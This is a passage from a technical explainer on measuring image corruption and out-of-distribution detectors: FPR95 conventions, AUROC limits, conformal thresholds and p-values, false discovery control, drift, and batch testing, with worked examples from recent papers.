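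In the normal model with equal spread, the two versions of FPR95 are equal, so confusing them doesn't change the result. For other distributions, they can differ widely. Detector A has an FPR95 of 90% if corrupted inputs are treated as the positive class and 47.5% if clean inputs are. For detector B, the two values are swapped. A table that mixed the conventions could make either detector look much better than the other.

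You can tell which version a paper uses from the sentence that describes which inputs the detector gets wrong. "OOD samples misclassified as in-distribution" means that clean inputs are positive. The word "positive" elsewhere in the paper is less reliable. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) calls its clean data the "Positive Domain", but sets the threshold from the scores of shifted images and measures FPR95 on clean ones.

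Some papers, such as *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), define FPR95 without naming the positive class. The code may show which class is positive, because it has to take a percentile of either the clean scores or the OOD scores. If it doesn't, a reader can compare the paper's FPR95 for a standard method with the value in a paper that states its convention, if both used the same network and data.

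### A scale from "Fail" to "Excellent"

A footnote by Hendrycks and Gimpel gives a rough scale that splits AUROCs from 50% to 100% into five bands of ten percentage points, labeled from lowest to highest "Fail", "Poor", "Fair", "Good" and "Excellent". Hendrycks and Gimpel called the scale debatable and "imprecise", and the calculations above show why. In the normal model, the "Excellent" band, for an AUROC of at least 90%, includes detectors that catch 30% of corrupted inputs at an FPR of 1% and detectors that catch all of them. The noise detector that did worse than random flagging at its threshold falls in the "Good" band.

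A more careful scale would not solve the problem, because a detector's value depends on what happens after a flag. A "Fair" detector with an AUROC of 0.75 may be worth having if a flag only makes a phone ask the user to retake a photograph. At an FPR of 5%, it would catch about a quarter of the damaged photographs, and each false alarm would take the user a few seconds. An "Excellent" detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may not be worth having if a flag stops a production line that takes 10,000 clean photographs a day. At an FPR of 1%, it would stop the line unnecessarily 100 times a day and still miss half of the damaged photographs.

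The label also depends on the test set. Lee and AlRegib's method went from "Fail" to "Excellent" on the same traffic signs as the noise grew stronger.

### Recent measurements on corrupted photographs

Gabetni and colleagues tested more than two dozen detection methods that needed no examples of shifted images. All used a vision transformer, a type of neural network, to process the images. The clean data came from ImageNet. The shifted data included ImageNet-C and two collections without added damage: ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and GenImage, which contains AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, with shifted images as the positive class:

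| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% / 70.7% | 57.5% / 93.2% | 59.2% / 92.2% |
| Energy | 73.7% / 87.7% | 54.3% / 94.4% | 53.2% / 93.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.1% / 73.0% | 58.6% / 93.4% | 59.4% / 91.3% |
| Isolation forest | 74.9% / 55.4% | 55.2% / 97.4% | 61.3% / 90.2% |
| COPOD | 74.2% / 98.9% | 54.0% / 96.0% | 59.2% / 87.5% |
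| PaDiM | 85.6% / 33.7% | 50.3% / 95.2% | 62.4% / 80.9% |

The last three are general anomaly detection methods. An isolation forest measures how few random splits of the data isolate an input, while COPOD and PaDiM model the distribution of the network's features.

On ImageNet-C, the first five methods have AUROCs within 1.4 percentage points of each other, but their FPR95 ranges from 55% to 99%. The normal model would predict an FPR95 of about 76% for all of them. Catching 95% of the corrupted images with COPOD would require flagging almost every clean image too, because at least one corrupted image in 20 looked more normal than nearly all the clean ones.

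The ImageNet-V2 photographs are not damaged, so a detector of damage should have an AUROC close to 50% on them. The near-chance results there are a failure only if the goal is to detect any distribution shift.

Gabetni and colleagues' own method did much better, with an AUROC of 99.7% and an FPR95 of 1.3% on ImageNet-C. It learns from a pool of unlabelled images, half of which have the same kind of shift it has to detect. When they trained it on GenImage and tested it on ImageNet-C, the AUROC fell to 72.6% and the FPR95 rose to 64.8%.

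One pair of figures from these transfer tests is impossible. For training on ImageNet-V2 and testing on GenImage, the reported AUROC is 91.0% and the reported FPR95 is 0.36%. If a threshold catches 95% of shifted images and flags only 0.36% of clean ones, the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.9964, or about 94.7%. The pairs in the table above are all arithmetically possible, but this error is a reason for some caution about the other results.

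Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, studied damage to photographs from COCO, a collection used to train programs that locate objects. They gave each image one of the corruption types from the ImageNet-C family, at five severities. Their own method trains an addition to the object-locating network so that images with the same kind of damage get similar features. The score is then the distance from the average features of clean images. They compared it with methods that had seen only clean images, including Mahalanobis distance, GRAM (which uses correlations between features) and histograms of the network's activations. They report both versions of FPR95 under separate names, so it is possible to give the TPR at an FPR of 5% as well:

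| Method | Severity | AUROC | TPR at FPR 5% | FPR at TPR 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' method | 1 | 88.6% | 73.7% | 57.1% |
| | 3 | 89.8% | 79.0% | 39.0% |
| | 5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 8.8% |
| GRAM | 1 | 63.9% | 15.6% | 88.4% |
| | 3 | 77.8% | 35.9% | 78.5% |
| | 5 | 85.9% | 54.1% | 62.6% |
| Activation histograms | 1 | 64.4% | 11.0% | 85.2% |
| | 3 | 77.8% | 25.3% | 74.6% |
| | 5 | 86.2% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
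| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 62.9% | 20.1% | 89.1% |
| | 3 | 70.3% | 30.3% | 87.3% |
| | 5 | 74.6% | 42.7% | 82.8% |

At severity 3, GRAM and the activation histograms have almost the same AUROC, but their ROC curves cross. GRAM detects 36% of damaged images at an FPR of 5%, compared with 25% for the histograms, but it raises more false alarms than the histograms at a TPR of 95%. At severity 1, Mahalanobis distance has the lowest AUROC of the four methods but detects nearly twice as many damaged images as the histograms at an FPR of 5%.

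For an AUROC of 88.6%, the normal model predicts a TPR of 53% at an FPR of 5%. Becker and colleagues' method reached a TPR of 74% at severity 1, but its FPR at a TPR of 95% was higher than the model predicts. Its results for single corruption types explain both differences. At severity 1, the AUROC was 99.9% for Gaussian noise but only 55% for changes in brightness and for spatter. The mixed test set, like detector A's corrupted inputs, therefore contains some images that the method detects easily and others that it can hardly detect. A user would get far better results than the overall AUROC suggests if their camera produces noise, and far worse ones if it has exposure problems.

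Training on damaged images accounts for much of the method's lead. Becker and colleagues trained a plain classifier on the same features and the same kinds of artificial damage. Its AUROC was 85.4% at severity 1 and 90.2% at severity 5.

They also tested their method on driving photographs with real snow, fog and heavy rain. Before they added artificial weather to the training, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 91%. They do not give error rates at a threshold for these tests, but under the normal model, these AUROCs correspond to catching 13% to 60% of the bad-weather images at an FPR of 5%.

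### Partial AUROC, the threshold curve and TPR at a fixed FPR

A partial AUROC covers only the FPRs that matter to the user, for example 0 to 5%. Dividing the area by 0.05 gives the average TPR over that range. This average is also the chance that a random corrupted input outscores a random clean input from the highest-scoring 5% of clean inputs. Detectors A and B have the same full AUROC, but their averages over this range are 0.51 and 0.05. A score unrelated to corruption would get 0.025. Some software reports the area without dividing it, or rescales it so that chance is 0.5, so a partial AUROC is hard to interpret unless the paper states the range and the scaling.

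Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a different measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), because AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. Two of their simulated detectors have an AUROC of 100%, but one leaves a wide gap between clean and OOD scores, while the other leaves hardly any, so a small error in the threshold would make it misclassify many inputs. To compute the AUTC, they plot the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of OOD inputs missed) against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a detector that cannot separate the classes gets 0.5.

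The definition reduces to something simpler. The area under the FPR curve equals the average clean score, x̄₀. The area under the FNR curve equals one minus the average OOD score, x̄₁. So

AUTC = ½ − (x̄₁ − x̄₀)/2

The AUTC is therefore just the gap between the two averages in another form, with no allowance for the spread of the scores.

This makes the AUTC depend on the units of the scores. The ten example scores from the ROC table, divided by 10 to fit between 0 and 1, have averages of 0.38 and 0.62 and an AUTC of 0.38. Dividing them by 100 instead gives 0.488, which is close to chance, although the detector can make the same decisions as before. A steep increasing function that pushes scores of 3 and below towards 0 and higher scores towards 1 would bring the AUTC close to 0.2 without changing the order of any two images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC is sensitive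 to such transformations. The problem is serious for energy scores and Mahalanobis distances, which have no natural range from 0 to 1, so the result depends on how the researcher rescales them.

Their own experiment shows that a detector can have a better AUTC and still miss more OOD images. They compared ODIN, Liang and colleagues' method, with a network called SNGP on separating CIFAR-10 images from images in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. SNGP had the better AUTC (26%, against 34% for ODIN; lower is better). But at an FPR of 5%, SNGP missed 14% of the OOD images, while ODIN missed 4%. A wide gap between the averages is useful if scores are likely to drift after deployment, but it does not compensate for overlap at the threshold.

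The TPR at a fixed low FPR is the most direct of these measures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say that the threshold in any fixed-threshold measure must not be adjusted to the OOD data in the final test. The TPR at an FPR of 5% meets this condition because clean inputs alone determine the threshold, which stays the same for every type of damage. FPR95 with corrupted inputs as the positive class does not, because it uses a new threshold for every type and severity, and a user would need examples of the damage to set each one. With one threshold for all its tests, ODIN missed 4% of the TinyImageNet images (AUROC 99%), 11% of a set of scene photographs (98%) and 51% of a set of house-number images (90%).

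The disadvantage is that the threshold for a low FPR depends on very few clean inputs. With 1,000 clean inputs, only the ten highest scores determine the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and the true FPR at that threshold could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. In the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would have a TPR of 26% at an FPR of 0.7% and 34% at an FPR of 1.3%.

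## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

People who deploy a detector usually have plenty of clean inputs but few examples of the corruption it will face, so they have to set the threshold using clean data. This lets them control the false positive rate, but not the fraction of flags that are wrong, because that fraction also depends on how rare corruption is.

### A threshold from clean inputs

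The usual method needs a calibration set of n clean inputs that were not used to train the model or the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a rule for prediction intervals that also works for anomaly scores. For a target FPR of α, the threshold is the calibration score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, with the scores sorted from lowest to highest. With 999 inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and nine scores lie above it.

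The extra 1 accounts for the new input. With 100 calibration inputs, a plain 99th percentile leaves one score above the threshold, and a new clean input scores above it with probability 2/101, or about 2%. The rule picks the highest score instead, which lowers that probability to 1/101. With fewer than 99 inputs, even the highest score is too low for a target of 1%.

These probabilities are averages over all the calibration sets that chance might have produced. A user has only one, and if its threshold is too low, the extra false alarms continue for as long as the detector runs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the realised FPR varies. If scores never tie, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For a target of 1%, the middle 90% of this distribution is:

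| Calibration inputs | Realised FPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

If a threshold is set using 100 clean inputs and a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, there is a 13% chance that the true FPR is more than double the target. The relative spread of the true FPR is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target, so a lower target needs a larger calibration set. A spread of 10% takes 10,000 inputs at a target of 1%, and 100,000 at 0.1%. These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Frames from one video are correlated, so 10,000 of them set the threshold much less precisely than 10,000 independent inputs would.

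### A p-value for one input

The same ranking gives every new input a p-value of its own, called a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The five clean images from the ROC example, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, can serve as a tiny calibration set. A new image that scores 7 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. Any image that scores above 8, whether 9 or 9,000, has a p-value of 1/6. Flagging every input with p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the threshold rule.

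To see why the p-value is valid, suppose the new input is clean. Its score and the n calibration scores are then exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is as likely to be the highest as the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) or any further step up to 1, and

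P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only make the p-value larger, because a tied calibration score counts in full.

By this argument, even a score unrelated to damage gives valid p-values. At α = 1%, it flags 1% of the clean inputs and 1% of the corrupted ones.

A conformal p-value is for a single input, whereas the p-value of a two-sample test is for two groups. A conformal p-value also need not shrink as the data grow. With more calibration inputs, it gets closer to the share of clean inputs that score at least as high as the new input. Averaged over corrupted inputs, that share is 1 − AUROC, apart from ties. So a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 gives corrupted inputs an average p-value of about 0.10, even with a million calibration inputs.

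A conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study a version that removes this floor with a random number U between 0 and 1:

p = (A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1)

Here A is the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, and E is the number that tie with it. With nine calibration inputs, an image that outscores all of them gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.1. At α = 5%, the detector flags a random half of such images. The smoothed p-value is valid even with ties, but Deng and Fu conclude that smoothing does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

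The guarantee also applies only to the overall FPR on clean inputs, not the rate for each type of input. Suppose 10% of a camera's clean photographs are taken at night. An overall FPR of 1% could consist of 0.1% by day and 9.1% at night. A separate calibration set for night photographs would fix this, if there are enough of them. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops localized p-values for novelties that depend on context.

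### Goodness-of-fit tests on a single image

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could come from a specified distribution. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) shows how to treat a single image as a sample of thousands. It trains a continuous normalising flow, a reversible model that turns random noise into images. A perfect flow, run backwards on a clean CIFAR-10 image, would return 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each colour value.

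The SITN method computes two statistics from the returned numbers. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, measures how far their distribution is from normal. The second measures how unevenly their power is spread across frequencies, to detect repeating patterns. SITN ranks each statistic against its values on clean calibration images, expresses the rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, and uses the larger fraction as the anomaly score.

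This maximum needs its own calibration. If the two statistics were independent, a clean image would exceed 0.99 on at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use one half of the calibration set to rank each statistic and the other half to set the threshold for the maximum.

Calibration also protects against false alarms caused by an imperfect flow. With 3,072 numbers per image, a textbook Anderson–Darling test could reject clean images because of tiny errors in the flow, just as a two-sample test with large samples can detect a trivial difference. Comparing each image with clean images avoids this. According to Bomatter and colleagues, a worse flow leads to more misses but does not raise the FPR.

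They describe this as "strict control" of the false positive rate (FPR), but the bound they prove is loose. With a target of 1% and 5,000 calibration images, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, it guarantees with 90% confidence only that the FPR is below about 14%. Applying the conformal formula to the combined scores in the second half would guarantee an average FPR of at most 1%. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the actual FPR was close to the target.

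A detector with a valid threshold can still miss some kinds of damage. On 19 types of corruption applied to CIFAR-10, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the flow's own likelihood. It reached 1.00 for impulse noise and 0.97 for JPEG compression, but only 0.64 for fog and 0.60 for changes in contrast. It also gave high scores to some clean images with large plain backgrounds, which the flow failed to turn into normally distributed noise. In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari propose a similar test, also with recalibrated p-values, and find the p-values useful for detection if the flow fits the data well enough.

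### False alarms when corruption is rare

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, of which 100 are corrupted. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and an FPR of 1% catches about 30 of the corrupted inputs if clean and corrupted scores are normally distributed with equal spread. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean inputs, producing 999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are corrupted, is 30/1,029, or about 3%.

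Better detectors help less than one might expect:

| AUROC | FPR | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 30 | 999 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.05% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

At an FPR of 1%, even a detector that caught all 100 corrupted inputs would have a precision of only 9%. Raising precision requires lowering the FPR, which makes the detector miss more corrupted inputs.

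The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are corrupted, then

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The ratio TPR/FPR describes the detector at its threshold, while π/(1 − π) depends only on how common corrupted inputs are where the detector runs. The first detector in the table would have a precision of 97% on a test set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted inputs, but only 3% at the same threshold when one input in 1,000 is corrupted.

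*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) targets an FPR of 0.1%, which still means a false alarm roughly every three hours if data arrive every ten seconds.

### Precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) as the threshold changes. Unlike a ROC curve, it shows the effect of false alarms when the class being detected is rare. A common summary of the area under the curve is average precision, the sum of the precisions at each new level of recall, each weighted by the increase in recall.

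In the ten-image example, the corrupted images score 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Lowering the threshold to include each in turn gives precisions of 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/7. Each step raises recall by a fifth, so the average precision is the mean of these values, 0.76. If the test set contained ten copies of every clean image, the precisions would be 1, 2/12, 3/13, 4/24 and 5/25. The average precision would drop to 0.35, while the AUROC would still be 0.78.

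*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a larger example with two groups of patients. Healthy people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so do ill people's. Average precision is 0.918 in the group where half of the patients are ill and 0.463 in the group where 5% are. At one threshold, precision is 94.4% in the first group and 47.2% in the second, although the TPR is 17 times the FPR in both. With a base rate of 0.1%, precision at that threshold would be less than 2%.

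*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) shows that an uninformative score has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the base rate, so chance level also varies with the test set. A test set with every clean ImageNet photograph and all 75 of its ImageNet-C versions has a base rate of 75/76. A useless detector would therefore get an area of 0.987, which would look excellent to a reader who took 0.5 for chance level.

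A reader can convert a single point on the curve to another base rate with the formula above, because precision, recall and the old base rate together determine the FPR. The area under the curve alone is not enough for this conversion. Precision–recall–gain curves rescale both axes to reduce the dependence on the base rate. But *meval* (2025), a paper on a software package for evaluating models, warns that the area under these curves is often undefined for small samples with few positives, which are common when a fault is rare.

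### Controlling the share of false alarms

A user who checks flagged inputs by hand may prefer to limit the share of flags that are wrong. This share, the false discovery proportion, equals one minus precision and is defined as zero when nothing is flagged. Its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR).

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR by adapting the threshold to the p-values. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k inputs. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.6 with α = 10%, the limits αk/m are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first four inputs. It requires all m p-values at once, so it suits a nightly review better than a live alarm.

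In the example with 100,000 inputs, an AUROC of 0.99 and α = 10% would give about 25 flags under the normal model, of which 22 would be correct. With an AUROC of 0.90, the procedure would flag almost nothing, because no threshold that catches a useful number of corrupted inputs has a precision near 90%.

The floor on conformal p-values is a serious obstacle here. The 25 flags require p-values of about 0.000025, and therefore at least 40,000 calibration inputs. In general, according to Deng and Fu, the procedure must flag either at least m/(α(n + 1)) inputs or none. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the minimum in this example is 1,000 flags, although only 100 inputs are corrupted.

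Another problem is that the original proof for the procedure assumes independent p-values, while conformal p-values from one calibration set are dependent. If the set happens to contain too few high scores, the p-values of all new inputs will be too low. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two clean inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over many pairs and causes Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into one test, to raise too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, its 5% test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

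The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR because the dependence between the p-values is positive. Roughly, this means that a low p-value for one clean input never makes low p-values for the others less likely. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have the required form of positive dependence, so the FDR is at most α times the share of clean inputs.

This FDR guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues propose "calibration-conditional" p-values for users who have to rely on a single set. Their method raises each ordinary p-value enough that, for at least 90% of calibration sets (or another chosen share), the p-values are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.005.

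The adjustment can cost many detections. Bates and colleagues tested it on benchmark data with an isolation forest as the detector, 10% outliers in each test set and a target FDR of 20%. The table shows the FDR that 90% of calibration sets stayed below, and the average share of outliers found:

| Data | FDR, ordinary | FDR, adjusted | Found, ordinary | Found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
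| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The stronger guarantee removes almost no detections on the shuttle data, where the detector separates the classes well, but it removes more than three quarters of them on the digits. On another data set, ALOI, both versions found essentially no outliers, even though their p-values were valid.

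Even with a correct FDR, a user can't tell how many of today's flags are wrong. The user might also relax α after seeing too few flags, which invalidates the guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper bound on the actual false discovery proportion that holds at all thresholds simultaneously.

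Their method works because, without ties, the joint distribution of clean inputs' conformal p-values depends only on the number of calibration inputs and the number of new ones. A computer can therefore simulate it without any information about the images or the score. The simulations give a curve that limits, with 90% confidence, how many clean inputs have p-values below each threshold. Dividing this limit by the number of flags gives the bound. If the limit is 20 clean inputs and the detector has flagged 50, at least 30 of the flags are correct.

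In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 new inputs, a tenth of which were outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who raises α in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the inputs. The final α was lower than the true share of wrong selections, while the new bound stayed above it. Because the bound has to hold at all thresholds, it can be higher than necessary at any particular one.

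### When clean inputs drift

All these guarantees require new clean inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration set. A new lens or a change of season can break this assumption. In the normal model, a rise of half a standard deviation in all clean scores raises the FPR from 1% to 3.4%, and the false alarms in the example from 999 to about 3,400. A drop of half a standard deviation in all scores is harder to notice because false alarms become rarer, but the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 then catches only 16 of the 100 corrupted inputs instead of 30.

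The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs confirmed to be clean. An ordinary drift test run every day at p < 0.05 raises about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes a monitor for a model's probability estimates that limits the chance of raising any false alarm, however long it runs.

The threshold can also adjust itself. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a common rule that raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after each alarm and lowers it by ηα after each input without one, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the speed of adjustment. As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate is α whatever happens to the inputs, so meeting the target does not show that the inputs are uncorrupted.

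With α = 1% and η = 0.1, a fault that permanently raises every score by one standard deviation causes about 1/0.1 = 10 extra alarms in total. By then the threshold has also risen by one standard deviation, so the alarm rate returns to 1% with the fault still present. If dirt builds up on the lens and raises the scores by 0.0001 standard deviations per input, the alarm rate is only 1.1%, even though the scores rise by ten standard deviations over 100,000 inputs.

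Atarmla also proves a limit for all detectors. A detector that maintains its false alarm rate during any harmless drift up to a certain speed cannot reliably detect a fault that changes the scores at up to twice that speed, because harmless drift plus the fault can look exactly like a different harmless drift. To catch such faults, someone has to inspect inputs now and then or compare them with a fixed reference.

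Weighting the calibration scores is a less drastic change. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns these weights to keep the false alarm rate near its target when the data are not exchangeable. But weighting weakens the theoretical guarantees when many inputs are tested at once. *Almost Controlled* (2026) calculates a limiting case with 32 inputs in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to weighted p-values, has an FDR of 11.1% against a target of 10%.

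### Choosing the threshold by cost

An FPR of 1% is a convention, and the right value depends on what errors cost. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm F. Flagging an input with score s is worthwhile if the expected cost of missing it exceeds that of a false alarm. With f₁ and f₀ for the score densities of corrupted and clean inputs, the condition is

f₁(s) / f₀(s) > (1 − π)F / (πM)

In the normal model this gives a threshold of

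t = d/2 + ln[(1 − π)F / (πM)] / d

The detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has a d of 3.29. If it screens the same 100,000 inputs, 100 of them corrupted, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 1.64. The detector then catches 95 of the corrupted inputs and raises about 5,000 false alarms. Its precision is below 2%, but it reduces the total harm from errors by 90% compared with having no detector.

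If a miss is only ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 3.04, which catches 60 corrupted inputs and raises about 117 false alarms. The total harm is then equivalent to about 520 false alarms, compared with 1,000 without a detector. At the conventional FPR of 1%, it would be equivalent to about 1,170, which is worse than having no detector. With an AUROC of 0.90, even the best threshold reduces the harm by only about 2%.

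*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) makes this kind of choice for an inspection robot without a formula. It accepts some missed failures in return for fewer false alarms because it considers avoiding false alarms more important for safe deployment. It also does not assume that the conformal guarantee holds, because the robot's surroundings and hardware can change after calibration.

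A threshold based on costs requires estimates of the base rate and of how corrupted inputs score, and both may be guesses for an unseen fault. An owner who has only clean data can start from the number of false alarms staff can check. If they can check 50 a day from 100,000 inputs, the FPR has to be about 0.05%. Keeping the actual rate within roughly 10% of that target takes about 200,000 clean calibration inputs.

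## Testing a batch instead of a single input

A slightly dirty lens might raise every anomaly score from a camera by a third of a standard deviation. No threshold on single photographs would catch that reliably, but the average score of a day's photographs would clearly rise. The average is often enough, because the lens needs cleaning regardless of which photographs were affected.

### How averaging separates batches

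In the normal model with equal spread, averaging k independent scores leaves the gap between the means at d but divides the standard deviation by √k. The averages of clean and corrupted batches are therefore d√k standard deviations apart, which gives

batch AUROC = Φ(d√k/√2) = Φ(√k · Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

For a score with an AUROC of 0.60, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253. A batch of 25 multiplies this by five, so the batch AUROC is Φ(1.27), or about 0.90. A batch of 100 multiplies it by ten, which raises the batch AUROC to 0.99.

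This assumes that every input in the batch is corrupted. If only a share π is, the gap between the averages shrinks to πd, and the batch needs 1/π² times as many inputs for the same AUROC. With 10% corrupted, a batch of 100 has an AUROC of about 0.60, no better than one fully corrupted input. The table also gives the power, which is the chance of detecting a real shift, for a threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of clean batches:

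| Batch size | AUROC, all corrupted | Power | AUROC, 10% corrupted | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.51 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 30% | 0.53 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.90 | 56% | 0.55 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 97% | 0.60 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.79 | 30% |

The inputs also have to be independent. If the scores within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the batch AUROC never gets above 0.79, however large the batch.

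The average is a poor summary when damage is rare but severe. Suppose one input in a batch of 100 is corrupted, and its score comes from a distribution centered four standard deviations above the clean mean. The batch average then shifts by 0.4 of its own standard deviation, so a test on it has a power of 11%. A test on the highest score in the batch, with the same 5% false alarm rate, has a power of about 78%. The average is much better than the maximum for detecting a fault that affects every input slightly.

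### Batch size, power and delay

A larger batch gives more power, but the user has to wait for it to fill. To compare batch sizes fairly, the false alarm rate per input should be the same, because small batches bring more tests. Suppose the user accepts one false alarm per 10,000 clean inputs on average, so a batch of k inputs can have a false alarm rate of k/10,000. If a fault starts at the beginning of a batch and affects every input, the average wait for an alarm is k divided by the power. For the score with an AUROC of 0.60:

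| Batch size | Power per batch | Average inputs until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 400 |
| 25 | 16% | 160 |
| 50 | 48% | 104 |
| 100 | 90% | 112 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 200 |

The best batch size here is between 50 and 100, but smaller batches would detect a worse fault sooner. For a fault on which the same score has an AUROC of 0.95, batches of three would raise the alarm after about four inputs, while a batch of 100 would still take 100.

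A report of a detector's power should therefore state the batch size, the share of corrupted inputs and the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the 97% power in the first table would be 90%. The false alarm rate should also be measured on many clean batches. If 20 clean batches produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Windows of photographs and groups of measurements

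*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested batches of 10 to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The shifts to be detected included noise, rotation, zooming out, adversarial changes and two collections of difficult natural images. The simplest method was a t-test on the entropy of the classifier's output, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes.

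Their own method sets ten confidence thresholds, and uses 49,000 clean photographs to find a lower limit on the share of clean images that should pass each one. It then adds up how far a new batch falls short of these limits. These are the AUROCs for telling shifted batches from clean ones, averaged over the shifts, with a network called ResNet50:

| Method | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
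| Ten thresholds | 78% | 88% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 61% | 73% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| t-test on entropy | 64% | 73% | 74% | 84% | 90% |

The entropy test improved much more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. From an AUROC of 64% with ten images, it should have risen above 99.9% with 1,000. But the rule applies to one shift at a time, and these averages mix easy and hard shifts. With only ten images, every method reached at least 98% on one of the natural collections. On the other, ImageNet-O, the entropy test stayed between 39% and 64% for batches of up to 500. A larger batch multiplies the separation between averages, which doesn't help if the averages hardly differ.

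The ten-threshold method reached 99% on ImageNet-O with 50 images. In the example that Bar-Shalom and colleagues plot, the share of images passing the loosest threshold was normal, and the largest shortfall was at a threshold that about 40% of clean images pass. They repeated each experiment on only 15 random splits, so the results for single shifts are rough.

Averaging a single score also discards information when each image has several scores. *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection* (Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) treats an image's scores as one point in a multidimensional space and compares groups of points with a permutation test. The test statistic is the average distance between members of the same group, which is small when each group is compact and separate from the other.

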